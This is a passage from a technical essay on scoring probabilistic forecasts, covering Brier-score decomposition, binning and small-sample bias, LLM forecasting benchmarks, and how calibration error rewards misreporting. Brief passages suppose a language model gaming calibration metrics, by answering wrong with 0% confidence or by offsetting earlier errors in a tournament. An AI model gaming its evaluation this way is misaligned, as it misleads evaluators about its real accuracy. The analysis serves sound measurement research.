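V is the variance of the reports within bins, and C is twice the covariance between reports and outcomes within bins. V worsens the forecaster's score when reports within a bin vary, and C improves it to the extent that higher reports go with the events that occur.

Suppose we put the reports of 0.1 and 0.5 from the example into one bin. The bin has 70 forecasts, an average report of 0.271 and a frequency of 0.329. Reliability falls from 0.016 to 0.0143, but resolution falls from 0.0444 to 0.0290 because the calculation no longer separates the two reports. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is now 0.2317 instead of 0.218. Adding V, which is 0.0274, and subtracting C, which is 0.0411, brings the total back to 0.218.

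Wide bins can also hide miscalibration. If all 100 forecasts are in one bin, the average report is 0.46, the frequency is 0.44 and the reliability is 0.0004, so this overconfident forecaster looks almost perfectly calibrated. Its low reports are too low and its high reports are too high, so the errors nearly cancel in the average.

Stephenson and colleagues tested the effect on 4,928 forecasts of whether the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, but with very few bins the three standard parts added up to as much as 25% more. The researchers recommend including the two extra terms in resolution, which makes it less sensitive to bin width. Siegert's subtraction includes them in reliability instead. Two papers can therefore publish different reliability and resolution values for the same forecasts if they use different conventions.

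Language models mostly avoid this problem when they state percentages in multiples of five. There are only 21 such values, so each can have its own group.

### Small samples

Narrow groups hold fewer forecasts, so chance distorts their results more. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.5 for ten independent events that each have a probability of 0.5. The chance that exactly five occur is only about one in four. Any other number puts the point off the diagonal, so the forecaster looks miscalibrated. If the base rate is also near 0.5, the same chance deviation moves the point away from the horizontal line and makes the forecaster look more informative than it is.

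In a group of n forecasts with true frequency f, the observed frequency has a variance of f(1 − f)/n. Reliability weights each group by n/N, where N is the total number of forecasts, so each group adds a bias of f(1 − f)/N to the expected reliability. The total bias therefore grows with the number of groups and shrinks as N increases.

If the frequencies in the example were the true ones, the bias would add about 0.006 to reliability and 0.004 to resolution, and lower uncertainty by about 0.002. These effects cancel in the Brier score, which is unbiased. Correcting for the bias would reduce reliability from 0.016 to about 0.010, so chance may account for more than a third of the apparent miscalibration. Merkle and Hartman mention this bias as a weakness of Murphy's method and cite a 2012 paper on it by Ferro and Fricker.

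In the worst case, no two forecasts report the same probability, so each forms its own group and each observed frequency is 0 or 1. The resolution then equals the uncertainty, and the reliability equals the Brier score. This holds even if the reports are random numbers with enough decimal places that none repeat.

### Isotonic regression

The most common remedy is to assume that events are at least as frequent at higher reports as at lower ones. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) use isotonic regression, which fits the curve that comes closest to the outcomes without ever falling. The algorithm starts with a separate group for each report. It then pools any group that has a lower event frequency than the group just below it with that lower group, until no such pair remains.

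Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts each of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and that 7, 5 and 8 of the events occur, respectively. The frequency falls from 0.7 to 0.5 as the forecast rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so the algorithm pools those two groups into one group of 20 with a frequency of 0.6. This is below the last group's frequency of 0.8, so the algorithm stops. The 100-forecast table needs no pooling, because its frequencies already increase from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.7.

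As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, each flat stretch of the fitted curve acts as a bin, so the data, not the researcher, determine the bins. Two people with the same forecasts will get the same diagram. The fitted frequencies can also serve as the recalibrated forecasts in Siegert's subtraction, which gives a decomposition for any proper score. The diagrams can include bands that show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve would stray by chance.

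Isotonic regression discards information that points the wrong way. For the forecaster who is always wrong, the algorithm pools all the forecasts into one group, and the resolution falls from its maximum to zero. This is probably what most users want, since few would think to reverse a forecast. Some of the small-sample bias also remains, because the researcher fits the curve to the same outcomes used to judge the forecasts. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend estimating the recalibration on separate data.

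### Scores from different sets of questions

Raw Brier scores from question sets with different base rates are not comparable, because the uncertainty term differs. If only 5% of the events in a set occur, a forecaster who says 0.05 every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual questions. The forecaster in the table had useful information but got a worse score, 0.218, on questions whose base rate was much closer to 50%.

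Dividing the Brier score by the uncertainty partly solves this problem. The *skill score*, 1 − Brier score/uncertainty, is 0 for a forecaster who always gives the base rate and 1 for a perfect one. It is 0.115 for the 100 forecasts. However, two sets of questions can have the same base rate and still differ in difficulty. A set of coin tosses and a set of elections might both have a base rate of 50%, but perhaps half of the elections have a winner who was obvious months in advance. It is safest to compare forecasters on the same questions.

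Merkle and Hartman raise a deeper problem with question sets that cover many topics, as most tests of language models do. Unlike the base rate of rain, which is meaningful, the base rate of "yes" across questions about elections, share prices and epidemics depends on how the organizers happened to word them. The organizers could ask "Will the government survive?" or "Will the government fall?", and a consistent forecaster would get the same Brier score either way.

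The parts of the score would change, though. Suppose the organizers reverse the wording of the 40 questions to which our forecaster gave a probability of 0.1. Its forecasts for these questions become 0.9, and 32 of the 40 events occur. The Brier score is still 0.218, but the base rate is 0.68 and the uncertainty is 0.2176. The resolution falls from 0.0444 to 0.0139, although the forecaster has the same information as before. Merkle and Hartman propose repeating the calculation for many ways of matching up the answers and averaging the results. For mixed questions, a single resolution value is of little use unless it can be compared with another forecaster's value on the same questions with the same wording.

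### Decompositions of language model forecasts

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, decomposed language model forecasts on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. They drew 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 that had already resolved, in nine areas such as politics, sport and weather. Half had resolved by the end of 2024 and half after the middle of 2025. Each model gave a probability from the question alone, without a search engine or the market price.

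On the later questions, four Claude models (Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.1 and 4.6) had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for always forecasting the base rate. Of two smaller Qwen models from 2024, the larger scored 0.210, not significantly better than the base rate, and the other scored 0.234, significantly worse.

The paper gives Murphy's components for one model, which it identifies only as "Opus". The table sets them beside the worked example. (The parts do not always add up exactly, because of rounding.)

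| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.016 | 0.044 | 0.246 | 0.218 |
| Opus, questions resolved by end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| Opus, questions resolved after mid-2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

Opus scored 0.014 better on the later questions, even though it may have read about the earlier events in its training data. The whole improvement came from uncertainty, which was 0.018 lower for the later questions. Relative to the base rate, the model did slightly worse on them, with a skill score of 0.10 compared with 0.11 on the earlier questions. Its calibration improved, but its reports distinguished less well between events that happened and events that didn't.

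Results from the two Qwen models support the view that the later questions were easier. Li and colleagues put the end of Qwen's training data at October 2023 and treat both question sets as outside that data, yet the larger model's score also improved on the later set, from 0.231 to 0.210.

Li and colleagues also conclude that a question's subject matters much more than which Claude model answers it. This conclusion is less secure, because they compare raw Brier scores across subjects that may have different base rates. Base rates can't explain all the variation in scores, since Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same geopolitics questions, but there were only 34 of them.

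### How leaked outcomes inflate resolution

A model isn't forecasting if it has already read the outcome, whether in its training data or in a search result published after the event. Suppose a model with no foresight is given 100 questions, half of which resolve "yes". It has seen the outcomes of 20 of them, also split evenly, and correctly assigns 1 or 0 to those. It assigns 0.5 to the other 80. Its reliability is perfect and its resolution is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which is higher than Opus's on either set.

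If a model knows a representative share of the outcomes and gives the base rate for the rest, its resolution equals that share times the uncertainty. A leak therefore looks the same as skill in the decomposition, and it improves the Brier score by the full amount of that resolution.

Opus's resolution was higher on the earlier questions (0.048) than on the later ones (0.034), as a leak would produce. If memory were the only cause, the model would have had to recall about 7% of the earlier outcomes. The evidence for a leak is weak, because the 95% intervals overlap, the questions were different, and reliability was worse on the earlier questions, whereas exact recall should have improved it.

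Li and colleagues found that before 2025, the Claude models did about as well or slightly better on heavily traded questions than on obscure ones, and that after mid-2025 they did worse on the heavily traded ones. They take this as further evidence that models remember prominent events. But the larger Qwen model shows the same pattern, and according to the paper it could not have remembered any of the outcomes. Heavily traded questions may instead have become harder to predict.

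Answers to some of the later questions may also have leaked into the training data. According to the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ends in January 2026, and more than 40% of the later questions it answered had resolved by then. This problem affects Opus much less.

### Foresight Arena

The surest way to prevent leaks is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) does this with a public contest on open Polymarket questions. Each AI agent first submits a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecasts, so it can't change them later and its competitors can't see them. After the deadline, the agent reveals its forecasts. A program on a blockchain checks them against the fingerprint and scores them once the markets resolve.

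Agents receive a Brier score and an "Alpha Score", which is the market price's Brier score minus the agent's. Both forecasters face the same questions, so the uncertainty cancels:

Alpha = (agent's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's reliability − agent's reliability)

An agent can therefore beat the market by telling events apart better or by being better calibrated. Beating the market is much harder than beating the base rate. Siegert shows how much the reference matters, using forecasts of European summer temperatures and a score for continuous quantities. When he changed the reference from the long-run average to a forecast that used the previous year's temperature, the measured resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees.

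The component values that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov published come from a simulation of 50 rounds with seven questions each. They named the simulated agents after real models, but only as placeholders, so the values are not evidence about those models. The values illustrate what the decomposition would look like for different kinds of forecaster.

| Simulated forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
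|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent | 0.0107 | 0.0653 | 0.1945 |
| Market price | 0.0079 | 0.0581 | 0.1995 |
| Agent that copies the market with errors | 0.0063 | 0.0477 | 0.2072 |
| Random numbers | 0.0959 | 0.0091 | 0.3384 |

The uncertainty was 0.250 for all of them. The best agent was slightly worse calibrated than the market but had more resolution. The agent that copied the market was actually the best calibrated of the four, and it lost because random errors in its reports blurred the differences between questions. (A separate decomposition into bias, information and noise isolates this kind of error.)

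Random numbers contain no information about the outcomes, so their true resolution is zero. The measured value of 0.0091 comes from small-sample bias. With 350 forecasts in ten bins, chance alone should produce about 0.006.

The best agent led the market by 0.005, which was not statistically significant. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, an evaluator would need about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 0.02, and more than 5,500 to detect one of 0.005. Few tests of language models have been that large.

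### Models against human forecasters

Li and colleagues conclude that leading models barely beat the base rate. Their conclusion applies to older models that had no access to current information, so it is a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. The usual human standard is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. The two groups answered different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts their Brier scores for question difficulty. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017 and projected that models would catch up around November 2026. In July 2026, earlier than projected, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that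 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

The institute acknowledges that its human forecasts date from 2024 and that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the top systems may partly be copying market prices, and that a database can answer many of the questions. Good Judgment provides human forecasts to clients, so it has an interest in the outcome, but both objections are reasonable. A system that copies a good market price would have the market's resolution but add none of its own.

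The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professionals and bots answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The four best individual forecasters in the summer were all human.

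The systems that do this well are mostly specialized. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general-purpose models like ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, considers AI's main advantage over human forecasters to be its speed and capacity for research and analysis. An agent can do in half an hour what would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, so it can base nearly every step of a forecast on historical frequencies. This would mainly improve resolution, and it would explain why models that see only the question do so much worse.

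## How calibration measures reward misreporting

Researchers often report a forecaster's calibration as a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they group the forecasts by reported probability and average the absolute gaps between reported probability and observed frequency, weighting each group by its number of forecasts. ECE is the reliability term with absolute gaps in place of squared ones. The 100 forecasts in the worked example above have an ECE of 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10. A forecaster who answered 0.44 to all 100 questions would have an ECE of zero, because the observed frequency across all 100 is 0.44.

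The forecaster with the ECE of 0.10 was overconfident, so the comparison seems fair as a measure of calibration alone. But an honest forecaster can have the worse ECE even when all its credences are correct. In the following examples, the forecaster's credence always equals the true probability, so any report that differs from it is a misreport.

### An honest forecaster with a large error

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) describes a case where the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster reports each probability exactly, so each report is in a group of its own. The observed frequency in each group is then 0 or 1, which is at least 1/3 away from the report. The forecaster's ECE is therefore at least 1/3 however many questions it answers, and it averages 0.48.

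A forecaster who always says 0.5 has a single group of forecasts, in which about half of the events happen. With N questions, the expected ECE is about 0.4/√N, or 0.04 for 100 questions and 0.004 for 10,000. Even a forecaster who always says 0.55, which is miscalibrated, has an ECE near 0.05. The honest forecaster has the best expected Brier score, 0.241 compared with 0.250 for always saying 0.5.

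When every report is different, ECE equals absolute error, which is improper. Grouping adds another reason to misreport, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a group. Suppose the reports in one group add up to 3 more than the number of events that occurred, and those in another group add up to 2 less. The two groups contribute 5 to the total error, but only 1 if the forecaster merges them by replacing every report in both with their average. Merging groups this way never increases the total. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every report with the forecaster's average report never raises ECE or the other established calibration measures, whatever the outcomes.

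### What binning changes

The usual remedy is to group similar reports into bins. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an ECE of roughly √(m/N) for an honest forecaster whose N reports are spread over m bins, and roughly 1/√N for a constant forecaster. The honest forecaster's error now shrinks as the sample grows, so the floor of 1/3 disappears, but the constant forecaster still scores better. With ten bins of equal width, reports between 1/3 and 2/3 fall into four bins. On 1,000 questions, the honest forecaster then has an expected ECE of about 0.025, compared with 0.013 for always saying 0.5 and 0.015 for always saying 0.51.

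Rounding has much the same effect as binning. A language model that reported these probabilities rounded to multiples of five percent would use seven values. On 100 questions, its ECE would average about 0.10, compared with 0.04 for a model that answered 50% every time. Many published tests are small enough for this to matter.

The number of bins can even reverse which of two classifiers looks better calibrated. Lu and colleagues trained a small image classifier 40 times on different amounts of data, and tested saved versions of it on 5,000 photographs from 100 categories. With 2,000 bins, ECE had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the share of photographs misclassified. With 20 bins the correlation was about zero, and with five it was −0.28, so the more accurate versions tended to look worse calibrated. Lu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reward for misreporting. The correlation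 at 2,000 bins probably has a simpler cause, which is that each bin holds only two or three photographs. ECE is then mostly noise, and the noise is smaller for a classifier that is usually right. When they compared nine different networks, the correlation fell from 0.97 with 2,000 bins to 0.60 with five, but stayed positive.

### Cancelling earlier errors

A forecaster that learns each outcome before making its next forecast can achieve good calibration without knowing anything about the events. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), treat forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature. If the forecaster doesn't randomize, Nature can make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, which leaves every forecast at least 0.5 away from the observed frequency. Choosing forecasts partly at random prevents this, because Nature cannot anticipate them. Foster and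 Vohra proved that a forecaster that randomizes can bring its calibration error close to zero on any sequence of outcomes.

A forecaster that knows the true probabilities can use its later reports to cancel earlier errors. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with sets of three questions. The first event in each set has a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, which differs from set to set. The second event is certain not to happen, and the third is certain to happen.

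| Forecaster | Uncertain event | Certain not to happen | Certain to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | its true probability | 0 | 1 |
| Strategic, if the first event happened | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Strategic, if it did not | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In every set, the strategic forecaster reports 0.5 twice, for one event that happens and one that doesn't, and its reports of 0 and 1 are always right, so its ECE is zero. The honest forecaster is at least 1/4 away from the outcome on every uncertain event, and each of those reports is in its own group, so its ECE is at least 1/12. The honest forecaster's total error, before dividing by the number of questions, grows in proportion to N, while the strategic forecaster's stays at zero.

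The strategic forecaster's misreports are large, since it gives 50% to events whose outcomes it already knows. Its Brier score is 0.167, at least twice the honest forecaster's.

This example depends on the uncertain events all having different probabilities. If they all had probability 0.5, the honest forecaster would have only sampling error, which disappears in a long enough sequence. The strategic forecaster would still do better, and Haghtalab and colleagues show that this smaller advantage also exists under measures designed to be less erratic than ECE. One is the *smooth calibration error*, which treats nearly equal reports alike, so a tiny change in a report cannot move that report into a different group. The advantage also doesn't require events whose outcomes are certain. For any independent events with probabilities not too close to 0 or 1, the honest forecaster's total smooth calibration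 error grows like √N, while the total under some strategy grows far more slowly.

Most tests of language models can't be gamed this way, because the model answers each question separately and never learns the outcomes. Agents in a running tournament do learn them, so Foresight Arena, for example, could be gamed if it ranked agents by calibration instead of the Brier score.

### Calibeating

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) concludes that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration, since any forecaster can make its calibration error small. But the known methods for guaranteeing calibration ignore what the forecaster knows. Foster and Hart therefore asked whether a forecaster could become calibrated without losing resolution.

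"'Calibeating': Beating Forecasters at Their Own Game" shows how to recalibrate forecasts as they arrive, rather than in hindsight. The method replaces each report with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave that same report. If a weather forecaster says 70% and it has rained on 40% of the previous days with that forecast, the replacement is 40%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original forecaster's reliability term, the part of the score that measures miscalibration, even if the weather follows no stable pattern. The method works equally well whether the original forecaster believes its overconfident reports or is exaggerating, so its success doesn't show whether the forecaster is honest.

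In a sequel, *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2025) ask whether these guarantees depend on squared error. A method that guarantees calibration under the Brier score also does so under every bounded proper score, a class that excludes the logarithmic score. But one sequence of forecasts can calibeat another under the Brier score and fail to do so under the spherical score. The simple replacement rule still works for all bounded proper scores that change smoothly enough with the report.

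### A truthful calibration measure

A calibration measure is *truthful* if no report has a lower expected error than the honest one. The Brier score has this property, but it does not measure calibration, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a Brier score of 0.25. A calibration measure should approach zero as the sample grows if and only if the forecaster is calibrated.

Hartline and colleagues designed the first measure that meets these requirements and is exactly truthful, provided that the forecaster makes all its reports before learning any outcome and the outcomes are independent. Their *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB) splits the reports at a threshold q. In each of the two bins, one adds up report minus outcome and squares the total. ATB is the sum of the two squares, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and divided by N²:

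ATB = average over q of [(Σ(r − x) for r < q)² + (Σ(r − x) for r ≥ q)²] / N²

Suppose a forecaster reports 0.2 and 0.6, and only the second event happens. The errors are 0.2 and −0.4. Thresholds between 0.2 and 0.6 put the reports in separate bins, so the errors are squared separately and then added, which gives 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The remaining thresholds, 60% of the range, put both reports in one bin, so the errors are added before squaring, which gives (−0.2)² = 0.04. The average is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.104, and dividing by 2² gives an ATB of 0.026.

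The next table shows the expected results over all possible outcomes when the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6.

| Reports | Expected ECE | Expected ATB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.6 (honest) | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 (the average) | 0.256 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 and 0.7 (exaggerated) | 0.360 | 0.103 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 (both too high) | 0.460 | 0.172 |

Under ECE, two of the three misreports do better than honesty. Under ATB, none does. The proof relies on the fact that the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances. If p is the true probability, the expected squared total in a bin is

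(Σ(r − p))² + Σp(1 − p)

The first term comes from misreporting and is zero for an honest forecaster. The second is noise from chance variation. Summed over the bins, the noise includes each question once, so its total is the same however the questions are binned. A forecaster can change the bins by changing its reports, but it cannot reduce the noise that way. In the example, the noise is (0.16 + 0.24)/4 = 0.10, which equals the honest forecaster's expected ATB.

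The usual squared version of ECE divides each bin's squared total by the number of forecasts in the bin. Each bin then contributes about the same amount of noise, whatever its size, so a forecaster benefits from using fewer bins. Another solution is to sort the reports and cut the list into bins of equal size. Hartline and colleagues show that this version of squared ECE is truthful too, even though it still divides by bin size. Anyone who already computes ECE could easily make this change.

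The tie in the table arises because the forecaster knows the average probability of these two questions. If it must choose a reporting rule before the questions are drawn at random, every rule except honest reporting has a strictly worse expected ATB.

The advantage of honesty is very small, however. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the honest forecaster's expected ATB is 0.241/N and the constant forecaster's is 0.25/N. On a given set of questions, chance can easily make either forecaster's ATB twice its expected value. A larger sample does not help, because the noise shrinks at the same rate as the advantage. With the Brier score, a larger sample makes the same difference in knowledge easier to detect. ATB removes a reward for uninformative forecasts, but it is a poor way to find out which forecaster knows more.

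### Questions with several answers

For questions with more than two possible answers, Lu and colleagues treat each answer as a separate yes-or-no event, compute the squared binned error for each, and average the results. The resulting measure is truthful as long as the bins don't depend on the outcomes. In their repeated training runs of one classifier, the measure's correlation with the error rate was 0.99 with 2,000 bins and 0.88 with five. Part of this stability follows from the measure's definition, because its expected value for a calibrated classifier is proportional to the Brier score.

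In tests, language models more often give a single answer and the probability that it is correct. Lu and colleagues show that a measure that is truthful for yes-or-no forecasts is not truthful when applied to these confidences, because the forecaster chooses which answer is scored. Suppose three of ten possible answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the rest have zero. An honest forecaster picks the first, states 0.5, and has an expected error of 0.25/N. A forecaster who reports all ten as equally likely, with ties resolved in favour of the third, has a confidence of 0.1, is right 10% of the time, and has an expected error of only 0.09/N.

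They fix this by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by N. The totals become 0.75/N for the honest forecaster and 0.99/N for the other. Without such a correction, a language model that can write any answer could do better still by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. Its ECE and the Brier score of its confidences would both be zero, so anyone testing confidence this way should also report how many answers were right.

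### Why exact truthfulness fails in sequences

ATB's guarantee no longer holds when the forecaster sees earlier outcomes before making later forecasts. Suppose the forecaster reports 0.5 for a coin toss, the coin lands tails, and the next event is certain to happen. An honest report of 1 gives an ATB of 0.0625, while a report of 0.5 offsets the first error and reduces ATB to zero.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, August 2026) proves that any measure that approaches zero for calibrated forecasters but not for miscalibrated ones will sometimes reward misreporting. In a long enough sequence, there is always some situation in which misreporting has a lower expected error than honest reporting, even if the outcomes are independent.

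They introduce the idea with a measure that ignores the order of the forecasts. Suppose the first half of the events are fair coin tosses and the second half are certain to happen. Very rarely, every coin lands tails. The honest forecaster then looks badly miscalibrated, having said 0.5 for a long run of events that all failed to happen. A forecaster who keeps saying 0.5 through the second half looks perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of all the events happened. Any measure that can tell the two kinds of record apart must give the second a lower error. A forecaster who misreports only in this case therefore has a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

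For measures that do depend on order, the proof starts from a calibrated set of forecasts, all at 0.5, and changes the reports for events that happened to 1, one position at a time. At the end, the only 0.5s left are for events that didn't happen, so the set is miscalibrated and its expected error is higher than at the start. At least one of the changes must therefore have increased the error. The proof then constructs a sequence in which 1 is the honest report at that position, but a forecaster does better by reporting 0.5.

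*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) had already shown that a calibration measure cannot be exactly truthful if it also limits how much a decision-maker can lose by relying on the forecasts. Gokul and colleagues prove their result without that condition, and they note that Dewasurendra independently proved similar theorems.

The proof guarantees only a tiny gain from misreporting, because the situation it relies on may be very rare. Twenty coins, for example, all land tails about once in a million attempts. The proof therefore doesn't rule out measures under which honesty is nearly the best policy. Haghtalab and colleagues' measure selects each forecast with probability one half, computes the smooth calibration error on the selected forecasts, and averages over the possible selections. A forecaster can't precisely cancel its earlier errors if it doesn't know which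 ones will count. The honest forecaster's expected error is then at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable.

Gokul and colleagues bring that multiple extremely close to 1 for long sequences. They subtract an allowance for sampling error from the smooth calibration error, count negative results as zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. The allowance can be large. In one version, it is 0.1 for 10,000 forecasts, so the measure ignores any smooth calibration error below 0.1. A reasonably calibrated forecaster then receives a score of little more than a tenth of its Brier score.

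### Comparing language models by ECE

A model can achieve a low ECE by giving uninformative forecasts. If half of 1,000 yes-or-no questions resolve "yes", a model that assigns 50% to every question has an ECE of zero. Suppose a second model assigns 10% to half of the questions and 90% to the rest, and the events happen 15% and 85% of the time. Its ECE is higher, at 0.05, but its resolution is 0.12 rather than zero, and its Brier score is 0.13 rather than 0.25, where lower is better. Choosing by ECE alone would favor the first model, even though its forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

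This can happen even if no model is gaming the measure. A developer who tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the lowest ECE will tend to pick one that makes the model use fewer distinct percentages or stay closer to the average, whether or not its credences have changed. Choosing the prompt by its Brier score on the same questions avoids rewarding that loss of information.

ECE can still help diagnose a fault if researchers publish it with the Brier score or resolution, the number of questions and the binning method. They can also estimate how much of it is due to chance by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the model's reported probabilities and recomputing ECE. For the model that rounds to seven values and answers 100 questions, the simulated ECE would average about 0.10, so a measured ECE of 0.10 would not be evidence of miscalibration.

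## When a proper score stops rewarding honesty

Grading forecasts by the Brier score instead of ECE removes the reward for uninformative reports. But the proof that honest reporting gets the best expected Brier score assumes that the forecaster cares only about that score and that the report affects neither the event nor which forecasts are scored. When one of these assumptions fails, the report that best serves the forecaster can be far from their credence.

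### Contests

Suppose two forecasters each have a credence of 0.7, and a prize goes to the one with the better Brier score. If both report 0.7, they tie and each has an even chance of winning. If one reports 0.71 instead, it scores better whenever the event occurs, so it wins with probability 0.7. The misreport worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

The rival can reason the same way and report 0.72. Each forecaster does best by going higher than the other whenever the other reports less than 1, so the escalation ends only when both report 1. Neither then gains by lowering their report, because the lower report wins only if the event does not occur, which has a probability of 0.3. Each forecaster still wins half the time, but the reader now gets two forecasts of 1 for an event that both consider 70% likely.

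Most forecasters care about their score as well as their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modeled forecasters who care about both and found that one who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1. They also showed how a reader who knows about the competition can adjust the reported probabilities.

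When forecasters disagree, honesty can even make winning a competition impossible. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event occurs and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice never wins, even though she is the best forecaster.

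Real contestants do exploit this. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, to predict American college basketball games. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle afterwards that the winning method had modeled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games. Landgraf then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize, which need not be the most accurate one.

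Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Against a given set of rival entries, a report either wins or loses under each combination of outcomes, so there are only finitely many patterns of wins and losses. Since there are infinitely many credences, some different reports must share the same pattern and do equally well.

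Their solution is to hold a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With n forecasters, and with each score equal to 1 minus the Brier penalty, a forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

*Elicitation of probabilities using competitive scoring rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) introduced the idea of paying forecasters relative to the others' average. A forecaster cannot change the others' scores, so it maximizes its chance of winning by maximizing its own expected score. In the two-person example, a forecaster wins with probability 0.5 by reporting 0.7, with probability 0.49995 by reporting 0.71, and with probability 0.455 by reporting 1.

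However, the prize often goes to someone other than the best forecaster. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster almost always wins when there are enough of them, but the number needed can be very large. By a formula in Frongillo and colleagues, about 440,000 questions are enough to be 95% sure that the winner of a 100-person contest is within 0.1 of the best forecaster in mean squared error. If everyone could be trusted to be honest, giving the prize to the forecaster with the highest total score would need only about 1,500.

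Frongillo and colleagues close most of this gap by relaxing the requirement of exact honesty. They use a single lottery at the end, with odds that favor high total scores but change only slightly with any one report. Forecasters may still gain by misreporting slightly, but any report further than a chosen distance from their credence is always worse than some alternative. The number of questions needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of contestants, as it does when everyone is honest.

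Exaggeration can sometimes help the reader. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result that, under a common model of what forecasters know, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. This is probably because simple averages tend not to be extreme enough. A reader with honest forecasts can correct for this directly by using a better method to combine them.

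Public leaderboards create the same incentive for the developers of language models, who can choose a prompt or setting that makes the reported probabilities more extreme. The incentive does not apply to the model itself if it has no information about rivals when it answers a question. The Kaggle case is evidence about the behavior of a person who built a model and does not show that a model misreported.

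### Risk attitude

Suppose the client again pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier penalty. A forecaster who has a credence of 0.8 and reports it gets $96 if the event occurs and $36 if it doesn't, which is $84 on average. Reporting 0.5 pays $75 for certain. A person who dislikes risk may accept a lower average payment to reduce the gap between the two outcomes, and so report something between 0.5 and 0.8. For example, if the forecaster values money by its square root, so that $100 is worth only twice as much as $25, the best report is about 0.74.

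*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) solves this problem in theory by rewarding the forecaster with a chance of winning a fixed prize instead of with money. The dollar amounts above become percentages, so the honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the event occurs and a 36% chance if it doesn't. The forecaster either gets the prize or doesn't, so its attitude to risk makes no difference. It should maximize its overall chance of winning, which is 84% for the honest report of 0.8, 83% for 0.7 and 75% for 0.5.

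*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether people respond to these lotteries as the theory predicts. The experimenters told students the probability that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report it, so they knew what an honest report would be. They told all participants that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning $8. One group also saw the exact chance of winning for each possible report, while another received no numerical details.

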